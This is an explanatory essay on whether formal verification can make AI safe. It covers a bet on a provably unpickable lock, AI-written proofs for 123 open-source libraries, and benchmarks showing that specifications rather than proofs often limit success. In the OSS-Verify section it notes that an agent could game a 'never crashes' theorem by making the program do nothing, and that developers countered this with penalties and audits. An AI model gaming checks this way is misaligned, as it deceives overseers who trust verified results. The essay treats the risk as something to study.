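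Hatfield-Dodds likes the idea of more secure software but doesn't really consider it an AI safety agenda. Others reply that security and safety are hard to separate, since a developer who can't stop thieves from copying a model's weights can't control how they use it. *beliefs about formal methods and ai safety*, a post from October 2025, quotes a researcher who works on controlling untrusted AI systems as saying "my survival plan routes through SSH a lot", referring to a widely used protocol for logging in to remote computers. The post also says that security as a whole will still have holes, even where engineers have proved individual programs correct.

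Even in a suitable domain, a good specification may be hard to write. In the discussion of *Provably Safe AI*, Hatfield-Dodds challenges advocates to specify safety for a biology laboratory in a way that blocks dangerous outcomes but not valuable research. This may be harder than for a power grid, whose frequency everyone can measure, because a laboratory may use the same equipment and nearly the same steps to make a vaccine or a pathogen.

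Another participant in that discussion thought that requiring proofs for every potentially dangerous use of AI would almost certainly make the systems "cripplingly uncompetitive", even after a huge effort to improve verification. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds makes the related point that anyone can turn an AI that only answers questions into an agent by repeatedly asking it what a robot should do next and sending the answer to the robot.

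This is a good argument against relying on developers to put a gatekeeper around every AI, but a weaker one against putting a gatekeeper around the thing that needs protection. If the grid accepts only orders that pass the check, it doesn't matter whether an order comes from a careful company's model, somebody else's agent or a person. Omohundro favours infrastructure of this kind, partly because he expects that even small models on phones may become capable enough to do harm. Infrastructure owners would have to install the gatekeepers, but they wouldn't need every AI developer to cooperate.

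### A bet on an unpickable lock

The project list that Omohundro and Ben Goldhaber, another of Dalrymple's co-authors, drew up in 2024 includes a mechanical lock that provably can't be picked. Hatfield-Dodds called this a "beautifully compact crux" for the whole approach and offered to bet that nobody would attempt it, or that the attempt would fail. Goldhaber accepted, staking $1,000 against Hatfield-Dodds's $10,000. They agreed on these terms:

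| Outcome | Condition |
|---|---|
| Hatfield-Dodds wins at the end of 2026 | There is no formally verified design, or the proof doesn't rule out mechanical picking, or manufacturers have made fewer than three consistent copies |
| Goldhaber wins at the end of 2027 | Experts have made credible attempts to pick the lock, for example in an open contest at a hacker conference, and failed |
| Hatfield-Dodds wins after the first deadline | Someone picks the lock |
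| Neither wins, and each gives half the stake to charity | It is unclear whether anyone produced the lock, or nobody made a credible attempt to pick it |

The design must allow at least a thousand different secure keys, and the people who try to pick the lock can study it in advance. The moderators of the forum where the two made the bet will settle any dispute.

A lock raises some of the same difficulties as a frontier model, though it seems much simpler. A proof that it can't be picked needs a definition of "pick". One participant asked whether the definition would cover a key-shaped electronic device that senses pressure and adjusts its own cuts. The proof also needs a model of how metal parts move and bend when someone tampers with them. Omohundro proposes physically separating the part that reads the key from the part that decides whether it is correct, so that a picker can't learn anything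 about the right key by probing the keyhole. This would simplify the physical model, because the proof could ignore much of what a picker might do.

Goldhaber later put his chance of winning below 10%. He had expected at least one relevant project combining software with physical hardware to start within six months, and none had. He didn't concede, because he was unsure how much AI alone might speed up the work. At these stakes he breaks even with a 1 in 11 chance of winning, about 9%, ignoring the neutral outcome, so he no longer seems to think the bet clearly favours him. The first deadline is less than four weeks away as of early December 2026.

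Hatfield-Dodds also wins if nobody tries to build the lock, so a win at the first deadline might show only that the project attracted too little effort. Hatfield-Dodds has separately called guaranteed safe AI "vaporware", meaning a product that is announced but never delivered. Goldhaber thought this was unfair because less than a year had passed since Dalrymple and colleagues' paper and several funded projects had only just begun, but he agreed that there were no compelling demonstrations yet.

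## Evidence from software, where AI has made proofs cheaper

Software offers a partial natural experiment on the two obstacles. Proving something about a program used to take so much work that few people asked what else they wanted to prove. AI systems now write many of these proofs. If checking was the only obstacle, people should soon be able to prove whatever they want about a program. If specification was also an obstacle, it should now start to limit them.

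In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expected cheap AI-written proofs to change the economics of verification and shift the difficulty to defining the right specification. Galois, a company that specialises in verification, is more optimistic. Its *You Can’t Patch Your Way Out of This* describes proofs as the most difficult and time-consuming part of the work, and says AI can now automate them.

### From seL4 to 123 libraries

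The seL4 operating-system kernel, about 8,700 lines of C, is the usual benchmark for how much work proofs took before AI. Experts spent about two person-years building it and 20 person-years verifying it. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) puts the proof at 200,000 lines. The proof establishes functional correctness, meaning that the code does what its specification requires for every input.

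In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) announced that its model Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a collaboration with the company Theorem. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, describe how the method, called OSS-Verify, works:

1. Many libraries already come with a fuzz test, a small program that feeds random bytes to the library to see whether it crashes.
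2. OSS-Verify compiles the library and its fuzz test into one program for RISC-V, a family of processors. Extra checks in the program turn invalid memory accesses into crashes.
3. Software combines this program with formal models of the processor and of Linux, and generates the theorem that the program never crashes. Nobody writes any part of the theorem by hand.
4. A Claude agent writes a proof in the proof assistant Rocq, whose kernel checks it.
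5. If the agent finds a real bug, it patches the library and proves the theorem for the patched version.

An agent allowed to edit the program could cheat by making it do nothing, since such a program never crashes. The developers therefore penalised patches, gave extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affects, and audited every patch.

The agent proved the theorem for 239 test programs. Each one finishes normally on every input smaller than 64 megabytes, as long as the processor and the operating system behave as modelled. The work also uncovered hundreds of bugs. Some of them appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which random testing would be unlikely to include.

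| | seL4 | OSS-Verify |
|---|---|---|
| Code | A kernel of 8,700 lines of C | 239 test programs for 123 libraries |
| Property | The kernel does what its specification requires | The program never crashes on inputs under 64 megabytes |
| Source of the specification | Experts wrote it | Software generated it from existing tests |
| Author of the proof | Experts | A Claude agent |
| Length of the proof | 200,000 lines | About 180 million lines in total |

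(The last figure comes from OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report.)

The libraries have about 900 times as much proof as seL4, but most of it proves a much weaker property, that a program never crashes, and such a program can still give wrong answers. A large part of the work on seL4 also went into deciding what the kernel should do. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) notes that it took years of expert work on the specification "before a single proof mattered". Comparing seL4's 20 person-years with one run of an agent therefore exaggerates how much less work proofs now take, though the reduction is still very large.

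"Never crashes" is an unusually convenient property because it means the same thing for every program, so one template can serve 123 libraries. Most of what people want from software is specific to the program. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with logic bugs, which break the implicit rules for how software should work and rarely cause the kind of failure that automated tools detect. An online shop that charges a customer twice for one order doesn't crash, and a tool can't recognise the second charge as an error unless someone has told it that the shop should charge once per order.

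Some of the proofs cover more than crashes. A few of the fuzz tests compress data, decompress it and check that the result matches the original, so a proof that the test never fails covers that property too. According to OpenNET, Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of the compression library zlib conforms to RFC 1950, the published standard for its data format. In another part of the project, it generated an interpreter for a subset of Python, with a proof that the interpreter follows the semantics of CPython, the standard implementation. The interpreter and CPython agreed on 99.95% of more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs, and the disagreements were all known edge cases. In both cases, a written standard or a program that millions of people use already defined the correct behaviour.

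### A proof about one way to use a library

Lim and colleagues object that a fuzz test is a poor specification because nobody wrote it to be one. It usually calls the library's functions in one fixed order, so the proof covers only that order. Their example is a small library that reads data from a stream. A program opens the stream, reads from it any number of times, and closes it. The library stores the current position, and each read should stop at the end of the data.

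The library has a bug. Before it copies anything, it compares the number of bytes requested with the total length of the stream, when it should compare it with the number of bytes left. Suppose the stream holds 64 bytes and a program asks for 40 bytes twice:

- The first read copies bytes 1 to 40, as it should.
- The second read also asks for 40 bytes. Since 40 is less than 64, the library copies all 40, although only 24 are left.

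The second read therefore takes 16 bytes from beyond the end of the data. In a real library, those bytes might contain a password. But the fuzz test opens the stream, reads once and closes it. On a first read, the total length and the remaining length are the same, so the bug has no effect, and the theorem that the test never crashes is true. A developer who saw this library described as "verified" would probably think more had been proved than that the test never crashes.

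Calling the functions in random order would not help either, because some orders are mistakes by the caller, such as reading from a stream before opening it. If such a mistake caused a crash, the theorem would be false even if the library had no bugs. The specification has to separate legal orders from illegal ones, and the information needed to do so is spread across the code and the documentation.

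Lim and colleagues propose replacing fuzz tests with "verification harnesses", which turn input bytes into an arbitrary series of legal calls to a library. A proof that a harness never fails therefore covers every program that uses the library correctly. They used AI agents to build harnesses for 29 libraries, with one agent writing the ordering rules in temporal logic, and then checked the harnesses by hand. In the example, the harness allows a second read, and the attempted proof exposes the bug.

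Lim and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck has moved "from *how* to prove to *what* to prove". Their results suggest that both still matter. A proof about a verification harness has to cover arbitrarily long sequences of calls and all the state the library keeps between them, so it is harder than a proof about a fuzz test. The proofs for the 123 libraries were affordable partly because their specifications were so weak. Lim and colleagues have released the 29 harnesses as open challenges for AI provers.

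### When the agent has to decide what to prove

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real issues, such as bug reports, from open-source Python projects. An AI agent resolves an issue if its patch passes tests the agent can't see. *SWE-PROOF* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) provides a formal specification for each issue and measures how much these specifications helped Claude Opus 4.8.

In one issue, a plotting library cut off part of a histogram because it calculated the edges of the plot from a simplified set of points. The specification mainly requires that every point lie inside the edges and that each edge touch at least one point. Without the second requirement, the software could draw axes far too large for the histogram and still be proved correct.

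An agent wrote the specifications, but it could see the correct patch, the buggy code and the hidden tests. Each specification had to accept the correct code and reject both the buggy code and most versions of the correct code with one small change. Other language models also checked each specification by looking for correct programs it would reject and wrong ones it would accept. To keep the proofs manageable, Ma and colleagues modelled only the code that a patch changes. They replaced every other function that this code calls with a short assumption about what the function does, which they tested with random inputs but did not prove.

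They then gave Claude the issues with different amounts of help. The ranges cover three verification tools.

| What Claude received besides the issue | Issues resolved |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.0% |
| A verifier, with instructions to write its own specification | 83.8–85.6% |
| The location of the code to change | 88.2% |
| A verifier and the correct formal specification | 94.0–96.2% |
| The correct specification in structured plain language | 97.8% |

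Claude did not clearly benefit from writing its own specification. The problem was the specifications rather than the proofs. Requiring a proof against Claude's own specification changed its score by at most 1.6 percentage points, whereas only 46% to 61% of Claude's specifications passed an audit in a separate test. By far the most common fault was that a specification covered only some of the functions involved in an issue. For example, if another function had also distorted the histogram, a perfect specification of the edges would not have prevented that distortion.

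The correct specifications raised the average by 10.1 points, to 95.1%. They also showed which code to change, but that information alone accounted for only 3.2 points of the gain. The meaning of the rest depends on how Ma and colleagues made the specifications. A bug report often doesn't say what the software should do in a case that the hidden tests check, and a specification based on those tests can supply the answer. The experiment therefore measures how much it helps to know what people wanted, and plain language conveyed that at least as well as logic did.

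Formal specifications did better under a stricter assessment, in which other language models searched for inputs that a patch handled differently from the correct patch. The baseline pass rate fell from 85.0% to 58.2%, and the rate for patches written from plain-language specifications fell from 97.8% to 80.0%. Between 93.6% and 95.0% of patches with a correct formal specification and a proof still passed. The comparison somewhat favours the formal versions, because they only had to satisfy the specification, while the other patches lost credit for any difference from the correct patch.

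This is fairly strong evidence that the difficulty of stating the task correctly can delay verification even after proofs have become easy. The patches were small, though, averaging 14 changed lines. Ma and colleagues could produce correct specifications for all 500 issues only because programmers had already fixed the bugs. An agent couldn't work backwards in this way to specify harmlessness, because nobody has a finished solution for it to start from.

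### Where proofs are still the harder part

Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *VeriContest*, found something close to the opposite. Their benchmark has 1,006 problems from programming competitions. In separate tasks, models write code in Rust, write a formal specification from a problem's description, or prove that a given correct program meets a given correct specification. The last column of the table shows how often a model got the code, specification and proof all correct from the description alone.

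| Model | Code | Specification | Proof | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.51% | 57.16% | 13.82% | 6.76% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 95.43% | 27.24% | 12.52% | 3.58% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.14% | 22.56% | 12.92% | 3.68% |

To test which obstacle is binding, we can imagine removing each one in turn. If GPT-5.5 had a perfect prover, its specifications would still limit it to about 57%. If it had perfect specifications instead, its proofs would limit it to about 14%, even with correct code. Proving therefore holds it back much more than specification does, which counts against the claim that specification is now the main difficulty everywhere in software.

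But each model had only one attempt, without error messages from the verifier, and few people write proofs that way. On a subset of 200 problems, Xie and colleagues let GPT-5.5 see those messages and revise its proof. Its success rate rose from 14.5% after one round of repairs to 48.5% after ten. That is close to its score for specifications, though it wrote those in one attempt. The proofs are also long, with a median of 94 lines for 33 lines of code. The agent that verified the 123 libraries wrote far longer proofs, which suggests that persistence and feedback matter a lot.

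The three models are nearly equal at code and at proofs, but GPT-5.5 is more than twice as good as the others at specifications. A skill that differs so much between models of the same period can probably still improve a lot. This slightly weakens premise 2 of the thesis, that more effort with known methods won't soon produce a formal statement of harmlessness. The effect is only slight because the setters of a competition problem know the right answer and have written the description to leave no doubt about it.

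Even so, experts made mistakes. They had reviewed every specification in the benchmark, but when Xie and colleagues tested most of them against deliberately wrong outputs, 60 specifications accepted at least one. People rarely think to forbid answers that no sensible person would give. For example, one problem asks for the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, or −1 and −1 if the number isn't there. Its specification accepted −9 and −8 because nobody had written that −1 is the only negative position allowed.

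A low score for specifications can also reflect a failure to find proofs. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, had six models write specifications for 164 simple programming tasks. One task is to sort the items at every third position in a list, starting with the first, and leave the others alone, so that 9, 1, 3, 7 becomes 7, 1, 3, 9. A specification passed only if, for each right output in a large set of tests, a model proved that the specification accepted it, and no model could prove that it accepted any of the wrong outputs.

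The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, succeeded on 28.05% of the tasks, and the weakest on 1.22%. Yang and colleagues also ran specifications that experts had written and reviewed through the first half of this procedure, and the best prover could confirm only 30.49% of them. With these provers, no specification writer could have scored much higher than Gemini did, so its score is a poor measure of how well it writes specifications.

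### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

Companies that use AI for verification mostly report the shift that Kleppmann predicted. Category Labs' *finding bugs that frontier models miss* estimates that agents could now do over 95% of the work on a proof that took four person-weeks in July 2025. In Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, most of the human labour went into statements and definitions, which people reviewed over dozens of iterations. Reviewers can have to audit a thousand lines of definitions for a full cryptographic protocol, but they still found this much easier than checking every argument in the original paper by hand.

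Britain's ARIA has moved in the same direction since dropping its plan for specialised AI in November 2025. The Safeguarded AI programme's thesis of May 2026 says that what people have to trust is mainly the specifications and assumptions.

Tolmach and Klaus, who have a commercial interest because their employer sells verification services, give examples of what happens when nobody reviews the statements being proved. In one, a model had to formalise the false claim that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. The right answer is 45, because 3^(x+2) is 9 times 3^x. The model formalised the claim correctly, except that it made x a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, and in logic anything follows from an impossible assumption, so a proof assistant will accept a proof that the answer is 51.

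In another example, researchers asked Claude for a formal model of Etcd, a widely used database that uses an algorithm called Raft to keep copies of its data in agreement. Claude essentially reproduced the model from the appendix of the original Raft paper. It passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Such formal models, when written by frontier AI systems, scored nearly 100% for syntax and about 46% for agreement with the real program.

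Even a correct translation depends on decisions that can't be left to a prover. Before anyone verifies a queue that several programs share, someone has to decide whether items must leave in the order they arrived, whether the computer can run out of memory, and which operations other programs can interrupt. For ordinary software, an engineer who knows the product can usually answer these questions. Specifications are missing mostly because writing them takes labour and attention, which is the least serious of the reasons harmlessness might be hard to specify.

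### Structure that programs have and weights mostly lack

Cheaper proofs about software don't show that checking a frontier model has become cheap, because these proofs exploit structure that programmers put there. The *VeriContest* problem about positions in a sorted list is a good example. Its solution starts with a binary search for the first number that is at least as large as the target. The program keeps two markers, lo and hi, and repeatedly halves the stretch between them. The proof uses a loop invariant, a statement that is true before and after every pass through a loop:

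- Every number before lo is smaller than the target.
- Every number from hi onwards is at least as large as the target.

Each pass compares the number halfway between the markers with the target. If that number is smaller, so is everything before it, because the list is sorted, and the program moves lo just past it. Otherwise, everything from that point on is at least as large as the target, and the program moves hi there. Both statements stay true either way. When the markers meet, they must be at the first number at least as large as the target, or at the end of the list if there is none.

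The problem allows lists of up to 100,000 numbers between minus one billion and one billion. There are more than 10^400,000 such lists, compared with about 10^470 prompts that are 100 tokens long, so the number of inputs can't explain why a chatbot is so much harder to verify. The proof about the search is short because a programmer gave the variables lo and hi a meaning, and the invariant is a written statement of that meaning.

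Training adjusts a network's weights until its outputs score well, whether or not any short statement explains why they do. Any variables of this kind that the network learns are a by-product. Some networks learn a simple algorithm, such as the one for binary addition that Tegmark and his co-authors extracted, but nobody has found comparable structure behind most of what a language model does. Network verifiers therefore have to rely on bounds and case splits, which already work poorly on image transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters.

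Programs also come in parts that people can describe separately. Ma and colleagues could verify a 14-line change in a huge project because they could replace each function it called with a sentence or two of logic. A neural network has layers, but nobody knows a short statement about a chatbot's twentieth layer that would let a verifier ignore that layer's weights.

When a proof attempt fails, an engineer or an agent can also rewrite the program, as Claude did when it found bugs in the libraries. Developers can retrain a network, but they usually can't correct one fault and be sure that nothing else changes.

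The code that runs a chatbot is an ordinary program that reads the model's weights from a file, multiplies large tables of numbers, and picks a token. An agent could plausibly prove that this program never crashes and always returns a token from the vocabulary, whatever weights the file contains. But the theorem would hold for both a careful medical assistant and a model trained to recommend lethal doses. A proof that distinguishes between them has to use the specific weights, and nobody has shown that the methods that worked on the 123 libraries help with that.

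They should help much more with the ordinary software around a model, including gatekeepers, and so with the part of premise 4 that relies on engineers to arrange an easier check. But a gatekeeper will need the deeper kind of specification that Lim and colleagues want, since an AI may call it many times and in unexpected orders. For example, the booking assistant must not spend more than £500 without a customer's approval. A proof based on a test that makes a single payment could show that the software always blocks a payment of £501, but it would not rule out two payments of £300.
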